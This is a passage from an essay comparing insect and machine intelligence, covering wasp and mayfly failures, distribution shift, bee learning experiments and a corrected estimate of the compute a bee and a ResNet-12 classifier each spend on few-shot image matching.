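Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the origins of the anecdote about a wasp that repeats its routine each time its prey is moved. Wooldridge seems to have taken it from a popular biology book of 1931, and left out the end of the paragraph, which describes an American wasp that dragged its prey straight in after a few trials. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre did the original experiment and published the result in 1879. He did move one wasp's cricket forty times, but when he repeated the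 experiment with another colony of the same species, the wasps changed their behaviour after two or three trials.

Later researchers repeated the test on several kinds of digger wasp, some of which hunt grasshoppers or caterpillars. The first were George and Elizabeth Peckham, who disagreed with Fabre about how fixed instincts are. Gerard Baerends, Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann followed in the twentieth century. These are the main results Keijzer collected:

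| Researcher | Wasp | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Yellow-winged *Sphex* | 40 repeats by one wasp; two or three in another colony |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | One American *Sphex* | About four repeats on each of two days, seven on the last |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats, then the wasp dragged the prey in |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
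| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 American *Sphex* | 12 repeated all 15 times, 10 broke out sooner, 5 gave up looking for the prey, 4 didn't finish for other reasons |

The anecdote is therefore false of digger wasps in general, but some wasps do stay in the loop. Brockmann ran the most systematic of these tests, placing the prey in 15 different positions around the entrance, and more of her wasps stayed in the loop to the end than broke out of it. When she tested 14 of them again, four stayed in the loop and five escaped.

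It is also doubtful that the repetition is much of a failure. Brockmann thought that going back in was almost certainly useful, because prey easily gets stuck in the burrow. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round, so a wasp that skipped it would have to learn a new manoeuvre. At the end of each series, Brockmann left the prey where the wasp had put it, and the wasp always pulled it in, so the wasp lost only some time, a much less serious failure than a mayfly losing all her eggs.

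The same kinds of wasp can adjust their behaviour in other situations. Teschner watched one nesting on a steep slope fail six times to grab her caterpillar fast enough as she turned round. On the seventh try, she gripped it by the middle and held it back with her legs while she turned. Baerends found that *Ammophila adriaansei* looks after several nests at once. On a visit without food, the wasp checks how big the larva is and how many caterpillars are left, then adjusts her deliveries to that nest for the rest of the day and even the next.

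Keijzer suggests that the story survived partly because both sides of an old argument could use it. Fabre took it as evidence that insects have only instinct and people have something more, while Wooldridge and Dennett took it as a step towards explaining people as mechanisms too. Keijzer also thinks the story affects people somewhat like an exaggerated stimulus, because an animal that an experimenter can control completely no longer seems to act for itself.

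### Evolutionary traps and distribution shift

Biologists call the asphalt road an evolutionary trap, a case where a cue that once guided an animal well now leads it to a harmful choice. Suppose that 99 of every 100 strongly polarising surfaces near a stream used to be water, but only 60 are after people build roads and car parks. A mayfly that follows polarised light as before now goes wrong 40 times in 100 instead of once. The trap is serious only if the bad option is also about as attractive as the good one, or more so. If mayflies always chose the stream when they could detect both, few would die on the road.

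Evolutionary traps always involve a distribution shift, but most shifts don't create a trap. An animal in a new place may instead ignore what is new, adjust to it or do a little worse.

Artificial neural networks can make mistakes very like the mayfly's. If most of the cows in a network's training pictures are standing in fields, the network may come to rely on the grass and then miss a cow on a beach, an example Sara Beery and colleagues used in 2018. The mayfly and the network both depend on a cue that used to accompany the right answer but no longer does. Both are still following the same rule as before, and nothing in the earlier conditions would have revealed its weakness.

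The resemblance is weaker after the initial failure. Some of the wasps got out of their loop within minutes, and Fabian and colleagues saw circling insects disperse in a gust of wind. Animals can also learn from a mistake if they survive it and get another try. A bee makes many foraging trips and can change which flowers it visits. A mayfly has almost no such chance, because its adult life lasts only 24 to 48 hours, according to Science News' *Confused mayflies wreak havoc on a Pennsylvania bridge*, and the female dies as she releases her eggs.

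A population may still evolve when its individuals can't learn. Florian Altermatt and Dieter Ebert reported in 2016 that small ermine moths from brightly lit areas flew to a lamp less often than moths of the same species from dark areas. The researchers had raised both groups under the same conditions, so the difference was probably inherited.

A trained network with frozen parameters does none of this by itself. Its engineers have to notice the problem and retrain it or change the software around it. The network is therefore less independent than a wasp, but a repair can spread much faster than a gene. A single software fix could serve every taxi in Waymo's recall, whereas moths adapt over generations as the poorly suited ones die.

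Animals also tend to keep their other abilities when one fails. The mayflies over the road still faced into the breeze and performed the courtship dance of their species. When they went to roost after swarming, they settled on every kind of sheet, with no preference for the shiny black plastic. Only their choice of where to breed had gone wrong. A program that can only play *Breakout* has no other abilities left when a change in the rules defeats it. But a large language model that gets one question wrong because of a typing error can usually answer the next, so the difference is between narrow systems and broad ones, which now include some machines as well as mayflies.

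### Do smaller brains fail more?

If brittleness came from having few neurons, the smallest animals should make the most mistakes. Orb webs are a good test of this because a finished web records many decisions about where to put the thread. Eberhard (2011), in *Are smaller animals behaviourally limited?*, compared the webs of a tiny spider, whose young weigh about 0.005 milligrams, with those of relatives up to 10,000 times heavier. Across this study and an earlier one, three of the weaknesses he had predicted for very small spiders didn't appear, and four other trends ran in the opposite direction. One difference between species fit the prediction, and two further comparisons gave mixed results. Scientific American's *The Genius of Pinheads* reports that the number of mistakes was "exactly the same" at every size, but his results were less uniform than that.

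In *Complex behavioral plasticity is not reduced in spiderlings with miniature brains*, Quesada-Hidalgo, Eberhard and Barrantes (2021) tested how young *Leucauge argyra* spiders adjust their webs to confined spaces. They put spiderlings weighing about 0.1 to 1 milligram in cylinders 9 to 24 millimetres wide. In the wild, spiders of this size build across gaps of 6 to 20 centimetres. The spiderlings used fewer threads, spaced the sticky spiral more closely and altered the proportions of the web. On 16 of 17 measures, they adjusted to the available space in the same way as adults of about 80 milligrams had in an earlier experiment. They were as precise as the adults on ten measures, more precise on five and less precise on two.

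The spiders coped well with a large change despite their very small brains, but they had limits. In cylinders 5 millimetres wide, only two built anything like an orb web, and neither finished it. The adjustments that succeeded were larger versions of ones the species makes in the wild, so evolution had in a sense prepared the spiders for the cylinders, whereas it had not prepared mayflies for asphalt.

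The study's comparison of spiderlings with adults is weaker evidence about the number of neurons than it seems, because their brains differ greatly in size but may have almost the same number of cells. Using measurements of a closely related species, Quesada-Hidalgo and colleagues roughly estimated that a spiderling has 123,000 neurons and an adult 137,000, even though the spiderling's brain has only about 4% of the volume of the adult's. The spiderling's neurons are much smaller, and its brain fills nearly half of the front section of its body.

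Small spiders that build good webs may also do worse at other tasks. The blog NeuroDojo (2011) pointed out that they might devote a larger share of the brain to building webs than large spiders do. There is a hint of this trade-off in an experiment that Quesada-Hidalgo and colleagues cite, in which small spiderlings of a different species seemed to forget lost prey sooner than larger ones did. That task depended on memory, whereas spiders show little sign of learning when they build webs.

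Animals with much larger brains than insects can also fail when their surroundings change. Sea turtles hatch at night and crawl towards the brightest part of the low horizon, which on a dark beach is the sea. Where there are street lamps or hotels behind the beach, the hatchlings may crawl inland and die. Even a zebra finch has about 130 million neurons, over 100 times as many as a bee, yet birds fly into windows because the glass reflects trees and sky, or because they can see plants through it. Scott Loss and colleagues estimated in 2014 that collisions with buildings kill between 365 million and 988 million birds a year in the United States.

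These cases suggest that other things matter more than brain size in a trap, such as whether the animal has a second cue to check against the first and whether it survives the mistake. They don't prove that brain size is irrelevant, since nobody has given a mayfly and a finch the same test. Fabian and colleagues flew three oleander hawkmoths over the lamps that disrupted the flight of other insects, and all three stayed level. The researchers don't know why, but some species may rely less on light to tell which way is up.

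### How often animals fail

The field cases refute one form of the sceptic's argument, that brittleness alone makes a machine less intelligent than an insect. If even an insect's intelligence required robustness, many insects would lack it.

The sceptic can retreat to a weaker claim, that machines fail more often or more badly than insects do when conditions change. This may well be true, and a collection of foolish beetles is no evidence against it. What would count is a failure rate:

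failure rate = number of failures / number of times an animal met the change

Field reports usually record the animals that failed but not the ones that succeeded, so they don't give a failure rate. People notice a mass of dying mayflies on a road, but nobody counts the ones that laid their eggs in the creek. Counting both can give a very different rate from the one casual observation suggests. Fabian and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 2 of 50 moths released 85 metres from a lamp ended their flight there, a smaller share than the sight of moths around a porch lamp might suggest.

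Striking failures are also the ones people publish and retell. Schneirla called the ants' circling "a unique case" in the title of his paper. Fabre found both obstinate and adaptable colonies of the same wasp, but for most of a century readers outside entomology heard almost exclusively about the obstinate ones.

The way researchers choose what to study also introduces bias. Kriska and colleagues tested asphalt because they had watched mayflies lay eggs on it every year for a decade. Romanou and colleagues averaged their figures for language models over whole sets of questions, including the many where nothing went wrong. Comparing the worst known trap for a mayfly with a model's average loss in performance would make the insect look far too fragile. It is just as easy to make artificial networks look too fragile, because people deliberately search for images that mislead them and share the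 most absurd results.

In a fair comparison, researchers would choose the changes before knowing which ones cause failures, and would count successes as well as failures. Brockmann's study comes closest, since she made the same changes for each wasp and recorded which wasps coped, but it covers only one routine in one species.

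## Laboratory experiments on what insects can learn

In a laboratory, researchers can count an insect's successes as well as its failures, and they can set it problems its ancestors never faced. Most of this work is on honeybees and bumblebees, which will make repeated trips for sugar water. WBFO's *How do tiny little bee brains do so much?* points out that these bees are among the best-studied insects but may not be the cleverest.

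The laboratory results support the sceptic's first premise, that even an insect is flexible, much better than the field cases do. Most of the disagreement is about how the bees achieve this flexibility. Psychologists have been wary of that kind of question for more than a century, since the horse Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic but was found to be responding to unintentional cues from the people watching him.

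### Clever Hans and Morgan's canon

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired Berlin schoolteacher, showed audiences a horse called Clever Hans that seemed to do arithmetic. When someone asked Hans to add three and four, he tapped his hoof seven times. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was usually right if the questioner knew the answer and stood where Hans could see him, and hardly ever right otherwise. Without realising it, questioners bent forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the count reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw them straighten.

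Hans had a real skill that people mistook for arithmetic. To avoid the same mistake, an experimenter has to think of every cue that might accompany the right answer, then remove it or pair it with a wrong answer.

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had proposed a rule for such cases in 1894. Under this rule, now called Morgan's canon, nobody should credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one is enough to explain what it did. Morgan had seen his terrier lift the latch of a garden gate with its head by accident, then slowly get better at it. Someone who saw only the finished skill might have thought the dog understood latches.

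For bees, the lower process is usually association, a link between a cue or an action and a reward that grows stronger each time the two occur together. Under Morgan's canon, if association is enough to explain a bee's success, the experiment is not evidence of a higher process, though the bee may still be using one. Morgan later added that the canon doesn't exclude a higher process when there is independent evidence that the animal has it.

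### Same and different

In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues reported that honeybees could learn to choose whatever matched something they had just seen. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) describes the method. A bee flies into a Y-shaped maze past a sample at the entrance, such as a blue disc, and then chooses between two arms, one marked with blue and the other with yellow. The sugar is always in the arm that matches the sample. Both the sample and the side of the matching arm change from visit to visit, so learning to link sugar with one colour or one side doesn't help.

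After 60 trials, the researchers replaced the colours with vertical and horizontal black-and-white gratings that the bees had not seen in the maze. The bees chose the grating that matched the sample. Bees trained on gratings did the same with colours, and bees also transferred the rule between colours and smells. The researchers could also train bees to choose the arm that differed from the sample. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, a review of research on animal learning, calls the bees' transfer perfect and notes that nobody has shown matching across the senses even in non-human primates.

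Bees that succeed with new stimuli can't be relying on a learned link between a particular grating and sugar, because they haven't seen that grating before. Critics suggested that the bees might just have been staying with the last thing they saw, since foraging bees tend to keep visiting a kind of flower that has rewarded them. Giurfa replies that this habit depends on reward, and the sample never carried any. The habit also can't explain the bees that learned to choose the arm whose stimulus differed from the sample. He concedes that the bees were experienced foragers and that what they had learned outdoors may have helped, although they chose at random in the early trials.

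Bees remember the sample for only about five seconds. In a later experiment, they matched cards by the number of items on them, even when the colour, shape and arrangement changed. They managed this only with two or three items and sometimes failed with four.

Many psychologists had taken sameness to be an abstract concept that needs something like a mammal's cortex. Cope and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network inspired by the insect brain*, built a computer model of the mushroom bodies that learns it without one. The principle is easiest to follow with some invented numbers:

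1. Each stimulus excites its own set of Kenyon cells, the neurons that make up most of the mushroom bodies. Suppose that blue and yellow each produce a total response of 100.
2. The cells respond less to something they have just responded to. After the bee passes a blue sample, its response to blue drops to 60, while its response to yellow stays at 100.
3. Other neurons receive the summed activity of the Kenyon cells, regardless of which ones are active. At the fork in the maze, the total is 60 for the matching arm and 100 for the other.
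4. Sugar in the matching arm strengthens the tendency to approach whatever gives a low total. If the sugar is in the other arm, the bee learns to approach whatever gives a high total.

When gratings replace the colours, a horizontal sample reduces the response to horizontal stripes in the same way, so the learned preference works on the first try. The bee only has to detect which arm is more familiar, not represent a relation between two things.

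According to Giurfa, the model reproduced the bees' performance on both sameness and difference, along with simpler kinds of learning. This shows that familiarity could be enough to solve these tasks, though bees may solve them some other way. One way to find out would be to test whether a bee that had just seen two identical discs would choose two identical triangles over a square and a star. Familiarity would not help, because the bee would not have just seen any of those three shapes.

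### Learning from other bees

In 2017 Olli Loukola, Lars Chittka and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London reported that bumblebees could learn to move a small ball to the centre of a platform for sugar. Some learned by watching a trained bee, which always moved the farthest of three balls because the researchers had fixed the other two in place. When the observers were tested with all the balls loose, they generally took the nearest one, even if it was a different colour from the ball the trained bee had moved. Bees learned better from watching a real or model bee than from watching a ball moved by a hidden magnet.

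Observers that copied exactly would have fetched the far ball, but these bees took the nearest one. They had apparently learned that a ball should end up at the centre and found an easier way to get it there. A more modest reading is that watching taught them that balls and the centre matter, and they chose the ball because it was nearest. Felicity Muth, who studies bumblebees, told WBFO that the experiment showed "a kind of very specific form of cognition" that bees use in their natural environment.

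Some bumblebees can roll balls without a demonstration, so watching one mainly saved them time. *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023) reports the same result for a box that bees opened by pushing a tab. Bees with a trained demonstrator learned to open the box the way she did, but 13 bees in two colonies without a demonstrator also learned to open it within 12 days.

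Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) wanted a task that bees could learn only from others, so in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* they added a second step. A bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push a red tab that turned the lid and exposed the sugar. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened a box. One bee pushed a blue tab fully aside once but went no further. More time would probably not have helped much, because bumblebees in an earlier study foraged for an average of only about eight days before they died.

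Even the demonstrators were hard to train. They readily learned to push the red tab but wouldn't touch the blue one until the researchers put sugar under it, and they tended to give up as the researchers phased that sugar out. Training took about two days, and afterwards they often still tried the blocked red tab first.

The researchers then paired 15 untrained bees with demonstrators for 30 to 40 sessions of up to 20 minutes each. Five learned to open the box, though none had ever received a reward for moving the blue tab. Only two of the five went on to open at least ten boxes alone, the researchers' threshold for proficiency, but they had just 100 minutes to do it. Bees in general may fail more often than the two in three that failed here, because the researchers chose only the most motivated and reliable foragers.

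The five successful observers may have learned by association. Some demonstrators pushed the blue tab, walked or flew round, and then pushed the red one. Others squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement. Five of the ten observers that watched a demonstrator squeeze through learned, while none of the five that watched one go round did. Squeezing brings the first push close in time and space to the sugar, which makes the two easier to associate. Observers also followed close behind, often touching the demonstrator with their antennae, and so squeezed through the gap themselves. Bridges and colleagues point out that this would reproduce the demonstrator's movements without imitation.

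The evidence for that explanation is weak, since if five successes were spread at random over 15 bees, all five would fall among the ten with squeezing demonstrators about 8% of the time. But association explains simpler kinds of copying. Erika Dawson and colleagues reported in 2013 that bumblebees copied the flower colour that other bees chose if they had previously found sugar where other bees were feeding. Bees that had instead found a bitter liquid there avoided that colour, and bees with neither experience didn't copy. A bee can therefore copy others by linking bees with sugar, and then a colour with bees.

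This doesn't change the main result of the puzzle-box experiment. Whatever the observers learned from the demonstrators, they could then do something that no bee in three colonies had worked out alone.

### A ball under a flower

Wolfgang Köhler showed about a century ago that chimpanzees would stack boxes to reach a banana that hung too high. In June 2026, Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues in Finland published a similar experiment with bumblebees in *Science*. The bees had to roll a foam ball under an artificial flower and climb onto the ball.

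*Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* (Prisco, 2026) describes an arena about 10 centimetres across and 3.2 centimetres high. Bees could walk in it but not fly, and the ceiling was slightly too high for them to reach from the floor. They first learned that a blue ring on the floor, which served as a flower, held sugar. They also encountered a ball, which covered the flower in one stage of the preparation, so they had to push it away to feed. For the test, the researchers moved the flower to the ceiling, above one of four pits that the ball could settle into. Three-quarters of the bees with all of this preparation moved the ball under the flower and used it to reach the ring.

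Each bee had one test of up to 15 minutes. Bhambore told Scientific American that a very few found a solution the researchers hadn't intended, hanging from the ceiling to try to drink (*Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*).

The result with a visible flower could be luck. In NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps and elephants* (2026), Loukola says that bumblebees "love rolling balls" and acknowledges that they might have solved the first task just by playing. If a bee pushes a ball around for long enough, the ball will probably end up in the right pit, and the bee may then climb on it and notice the flower.

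To make success by luck less likely, the researchers ran a version in which a barrier hid the flower from where the ball started, and the bee had to roll the ball through an opening to the flower's side. According to Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates*, 16 of 22 bees did so. Another version had several barriers, and the researchers tested some bees on it without a flower to check whether they would push a ball through the openings anyway.

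In the last experiment, the bees first saw a flower above one of two compartments. The researchers then switched to red light, which bees can't see, and put the ball between the compartments, where screens blocked the bees' view of the flower. Of 30 bees, 23 rolled the ball into the correct compartment, 16 of them without trying the wrong side first. If the bees had chosen at random, the chance of 23 or more being right would have been less than three in a thousand. Raihani also notes in *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?* that random rolling would have sent the ball both ways.

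Random play is therefore a poor explanation, but some claims about the experiment go too far. In the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, Bhambore said that the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball". Yet *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (Bhambore, Akmeşe and colleagues, 2026) lists among the bees' earlier experiences one in which they "displaced the ball to access reward". This preparation didn't teach them the solution, because they had to push the ball away from the flower then and towards it in the test. But it did teach them that moving the ball can lead to sugar, and that the ball and the blue ring are found together just before a meal. A bee might have pushed the ball towards the ring because it had learned to expect sugar where the two met, without any idea of using the ball as a step.

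Bhambore also told Prisco that the bees solved the task "without any trial and error". Loukola told NPR that some needed longer and made more errors but kept going. The published data include a count of failed attempts to reach the flower, so at least some bees had a chance to learn during the test.

Remembering the hidden flower's position was probably also easier than it sounds. The flower stayed on the ceiling behind its screen, and the researchers recorded how often each bee inspected either compartment before moving the ball and between moves. A bee may have needed to remember the position only while walking back to the ball.

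James Nieh, a bee researcher at the University of California San Diego who wasn't involved, gave Prisco a more careful summary. He wrote that bees don't normally build platforms, but these bees could remember where a hidden goal was and move an object in relation to it. Even that shows a good deal of flexibility, because the bees combined a remembered place with an action that has no known use for bumblebees in the wild.

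### Bees that seem to count

Experiments on number are especially prone to the Clever Hans problem, because nearly everything else about a picture changes with the number of things in it. Suppose a researcher wants to compare one square with four squares of the same total area. One square with sides of 2 centimetres has an area of 4 square centimetres and a total edge length of 8 centimetres. Four squares with sides of 1 centimetre have the same total area but twice the edge length. If the researcher shrinks the four squares until their edges also add up to 8 centimetres, their total area falls to a quarter of the large square's. A bee could choose correctly by edge length in the first case and by area in the second, without counting.

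HaDi MaBouDi and colleagues reported in 2021 that bees learned to choose correctly when shown the sort of pictures common in experiments on number. Further tests showed that the bees had learned non-numerical features of the pictures. The researchers also built a model that picked out simple visual features and linked them with reward. It learned the same task without any representation of number, and it reproduced results that other researchers had taken as evidence that bees count.

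Some experiments avoid this flaw by varying the size and arrangement of the items. Bees in these experiments may respond to number itself, but the mechanism could still be very simple. In 2019 Vera Vasas and Lars Chittka published an artificial network that can tell small numbers apart with four units.

The network needs so few units because the way a bee flies does part of the work. People can see at a glance that a card has three spots on it. A bee flies up close and inspects the spots one after another, so its eyes receive a series of changes in brightness, one for each spot. What remains is to register each change and add it to a running total:

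new total = old total + 1 for each spot passed

With three black spots on a white card, the network's running total goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, regardless of the spots' size, position or spacing. A unit can hold the total between spots if it feeds its output back to itself. At the end, the network only has to compare the total with the one that earned a reward before.

Researchers have a similar dispute over whether bumble bees can learn rhythm in the abstract. In *Flexible, abstract rhythm perception in bumble bees*, Zeng, Barron and colleagues (2026) trained bees to tell apart two repeating sequences of flashes, balanced so that no single part of a sequence would give the answer. The bees still recognised the rhythms when the researchers played them faster or slower. Within weeks, Ning, ten Cate and colleagues (2026) replied in *Rhythm abstraction in bumble bees remains inconclusive* that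 it may be premature to conclude that the bees grasp rhythm abstractly. A clearer test would stretch or shrink the whole pattern in proportion, including the gaps, so that only the rhythm stayed the same.

### Bees and people shown the same scenes

Giving bees and people the same task and comparing what they learn is more informative than testing whether bees can do something that people can, as most experiments on bees do. Aurore Avarguès-Weber, József Fiser and colleagues made such a comparison in a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2020. They showed honeybees and human adults scenes made up of several shapes, without training either to look for any particular shape or combination, and then tested what each had learned.

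A viewer could pick up how often each shape appeared, how often two shapes appeared together, or how well one shape predicted another. The last two are easy to confuse. Suppose that a star and a cross appear together in ten scenes, and a disc and a triangle also appear together in ten. The star never appears without the cross, but the disc appears in ten more scenes without the triangle. The two pairs are equally common, but they differ in predictivity:

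predictivity = scenes with both shapes / scenes with the first shape

This is 10/10, or 100%, for the star and 10/20, or 50%, for the disc.

With little experience, the bees were sensitive to how often single shapes appeared. As they gained experience, they lost that sensitivity and became sensitive to how often shapes appeared together. They never learned how well one shape predicted another, whereas people learned all three. A model that stores fragments of scenes and counts how often each occurs was enough to reproduce the bees' results, but reproducing the human results required a model that works out which groups of shapes best explain the scenes.

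The study helps balance the better-known experiments because it tests for a limit on bees' learning as well as an ability. The limit applies only to what bees learn without being taught, and they might still learn predictivity if getting sugar depended on it.

### Does a simple mechanism make the feat less intelligent?

The discovery of a simple mechanism behind an ability does not justify the inference that the ability requires no intelligence. That inference would also rule out human intelligence, because a human brain consists of cells that do fairly simple things, and a complete explanation of how a person counts would eventually describe only parts that cannot count. *Cognitive primitives of the insect brain* (Waddell and Park, 2026) proposes that insects and people share some basic brain functions, and that studying these in insects will help to explain human thought. If so, some of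 the simple mechanisms cited to dismiss bees' abilities may also operate in human brains.

Whether a mechanism responds to the right thing matters more than how complex it is. The four-unit network is simpler than almost any brain, but it tracks number within its small range and will still be right when the spots change size. A bee that has learned to choose the picture with more edge will fail when the picture with more shapes has less edge. Its brain may be far more complicated than the network, but it is relying on a cue that happens to accompany the answer, as the mayfly relies on polarised light. The bee is therefore brittle by the definition used here, while the network is much narrower but not brittle.

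Morgan's canon gives less guidance here than it seems to, because it depends on ranking processes as higher or lower. Detecting familiarity sounds lower than having a concept of sameness, but if both lead to the same choices with every new colour, grating and smell, the experiment can't separate them, and the dispute is partly about what to call the ability. Only tests where the two predict different choices, such as the one with pairs, can distinguish them. The study of bees and people found such a case, since the counting model that was enough for bees couldn't reproduce what people learned.

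Machines and insects should be judged by the same standard, which is how well they do when accidental cues no longer point to the right answer. Anyone who credits a bee with grasping sameness because it passes tests with new stimuli can't dismiss an artificial network that passes them on the grounds that it only multiplies and adds. An image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them has relied on an accidental cue, as has a bee that learned edge length when the task was number, so anyone who discounts the classifier should also discount the bee.

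The model of sameness, the four-unit counter and the model of visual features each reproduce a small part of what a bee does, on inputs its makers prepared. A single bee does all of these things, and also flies and navigates. The models show how little machinery each feat needs, but they provide almost no evidence about how much one brain needs to perform them all.

In a 2026 commentary in *Science*, Lars Chittka and Stanley Heinze, a biologist at Lund University, ask, "What are the minimal neural requirements for intelligence itself?", according to Nautilus. They count an animal as intelligent if it can adjust to unfamiliar circumstances through cognition, without relying on instinct or trial and error. The bees' learning over 60 trials in Giurfa's maze doesn't meet this definition, though their first choices with new stimuli might. The ball experiment meets it only if the bees that succeeded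 weren't learning from their errors as they went.

The definition is also hard to apply to artificial networks, which acquire nearly all their abilities through something like trial and error. If a trained network solves a new kind of problem on its first attempt, whether it has as strong a case as a bee for meeting the definition depends on whether its training counts as evolution or as learning within a lifetime.

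Chittka and Heinze look for the answer in how a bumblebee's brain differs from a fruit fly's. The bumblebee has about 50 times as many Kenyon cells, which may explain its better memory. It also has extra wiring for navigation, which may help it plan routes between several food sources. Its system of chemical signals that adjust how neurons respond is more elaborate, which may help it act differently in situations that are similar but not identical. Chittka and Heinze suggest that the bumblebee's larger mushroom bodies may also have allowed new circuits to evolve that can recall a whole pattern from part of it, as the hippocampus does in mammals.

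It is still unclear whether bumblebees have kinds of neural circuit that flies lack or mostly have more of the same kinds. If they mostly have more of the same, neuron count would be a better guide to insect intelligence than it has seemed so far. If bees depend on new kinds of circuit, a machine with as much computing power as a bee could easily lack what makes the bee flexible.

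## Bees and image classifiers on a similar task

In a 2021 post signed Eleni Shor, guicost compared bees with an artificial network on nearly the same task, few-shot image classification, which means sorting pictures into categories after seeing very few examples of each. In a five-way one-shot test, the learner gets one labelled picture from each of five categories and must assign a new picture to one of them. guicost chose the task mainly because researchers had already tested both bees and machines on it, but also thought it relevant to forecasting because a system that picks up new categories quickly has learned something about how to learn.

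### Bees that match pictures

Shaowu Zhang and colleagues at the Australian National University published the bee experiment in 2004. A bee entered a maze and flew through a hole in the middle of a sample picture. From the next chamber it could see four pictures on the far wall, each with a tube in the centre. Only the tube in the matching picture led to sugar water, and the first tube the bee landed on counted as its choice.

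The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. The researchers trained the bees with one picture of each kind, changing the sample picture and shuffling the four choices every ten minutes. Tests began on the third day, after about 80 rewarded visits per bee. Over 1,132 visits, 19 bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The bees did just as well with two new sets of pictures, choosing correctly 62% and 61% of the time. In a harder test, the sample came from the training set and the other four pictures came from a different set, so none matched the sample exactly and the bee had to choose the one of the same kind. Without training on this test, the bees were still right about 60% of the time, even with pictures they had never seen. They also matched coloured pictures with grey versions.

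Zhang and colleagues checked whether the bees were using accidental cues, as Clever Hans did. When all the pictures were the same, the bees chose at random, so they weren't smelling the sugar. Bees could also learn to tell apart two pictures of the same kind, choosing correctly 63% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they weren't grouping the pictures just because they looked identical to them. They probably relied on a combination of fairly simple features, such as the blue sky above darker bush in all the landscapes. The researchers didn't claim that bees have a concept of a landscape.

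Calling this "one-shot" is generous, because the bees saw their one example of each kind dozens of times. They also got sugar for correct choices during the tests, and guicost calculates that each bee made about 28 visits in one of the harder tests. The bees may have learned somewhat during the tests, although the researchers kept each session to about two visits per bee and returned to the original training between sessions.

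### The network

For the machine, guicost used a system from *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019). The test used CIFAR-FS, a set of small photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in 100 categories of 600 each. Researchers normally train the system on 64 categories, tune it on 16 and test it on the other 20, so the final test contains only new categories.

The system uses a network called ResNet-12 to turn each picture into a long list of numbers that describe its features. A much simpler classifier then uses the lists for the example pictures to draw boundaries between the categories. In training, the program picks five categories, draws the boundaries from a few examples, and checks them on other pictures from the same categories. It then adjusts the network's parameters so that boundaries drawn this way work better, and repeats the process thousands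 of times. During the final test, the parameters stay fixed and only the boundaries change.

With one example from each of five new categories, the system was right 72.8% of the time. That version had also trained on the 16 tuning categories, and without them the figure was 72.0%. guicost found models with accuracies from about 70% to about 90% and picked this one because it was the closest to the bees, though it still clearly outperformed them. The bees had only four options, and guicost used a toy model to estimate that 60% accuracy with four options corresponds to about 55% with five. A cruder calculation gives a similar result. If a bee prefers the right picture to any one wrong picture with probability p, independently each time, then p³ = 0.6, and p⁴ is about 0.51.

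### A ratio of a thousand

guicost then estimated the computation behind one choice, on the assumption that the mushroom bodies, with a third of the bee's neurons, do most of the relevant work:

13 × 10⁹ FLOP/s × 1/3 × 5 seconds ≈ 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

The five-second figure is close to a guess. About ten bees made two visits each in a ten-minute session, or 30 seconds per visit, and choosing a picture takes only part of a visit. The one-third figure is also rough, because it leaves out the optic lobes, where an insect's brain first processes what the eyes see. Counting the whole brain would triple the result.

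To estimate the network's compute, guicost scaled down a published figure for ResNet-18, a related network with more layers and larger input pictures. This gave about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture, a thousandth of the bee's total.

### Counting the layers

The figure for the network is about 50 times too low. guicost said a direct count would be more accurate but didn't know how to do one. Lee and colleagues describe the layers in enough detail to make a direct count possible.

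Inside the network, a picture becomes a stack of channels, each a differently filtered version of it. In most layers, every number in an output channel is a weighted sum over a patch of three pixels by three in all the input channels:

multiply-adds = height × width × 9 × input channels × output channels

For a 32 × 32 picture with 64 channels in and 64 out, this comes to 37.7 million, the same figure that *PASCAL* (2025) lists for a layer of that shape in ResNet-18. The first block of ResNet-12 contains two such layers, and either one alone takes more computation than guicost allowed for the whole network. The full count, including the small shortcut connection in each block, is:

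| Block | Picture size | Output channels | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 × 32 | 64 | 77 million |
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 160 | 144 million |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 320 | 151 million |
| 4 | 4 × 4 | 640 | 151 million |
| **Total** | | | **523 million** |

A multiply-add is two FLOPs, so the network needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. *Elastic ViTs from Pretrained Models without Retraining* (2025) notes that some papers report multiply-adds and others report FLOPs, so the two are easy to confuse.

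The extrapolation went wrong in two ways. First, ResNet-12 has fewer layers than ResNet-18, but this version is wider and has more parameters (12.4 million against about 11.2 million), as *Constrained Few-shot Class-incremental Learning* (2022) points out. Second, scaling by picture area fails because engineers adapt ResNet-18 to small pictures by keeping them at full size through the early layers. *Benchmarking Test-Time Unsupervised Deep Neural Network Adaptation on Edge Devices* (2022) gives 0.56 billion multiply-adds for ResNet-18 on this kind of picture, which is more than guicost's starting figure for pictures with 12 times the area.

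With the corrected count, the bee uses about 20 times as much computation as the network, not 1,000.

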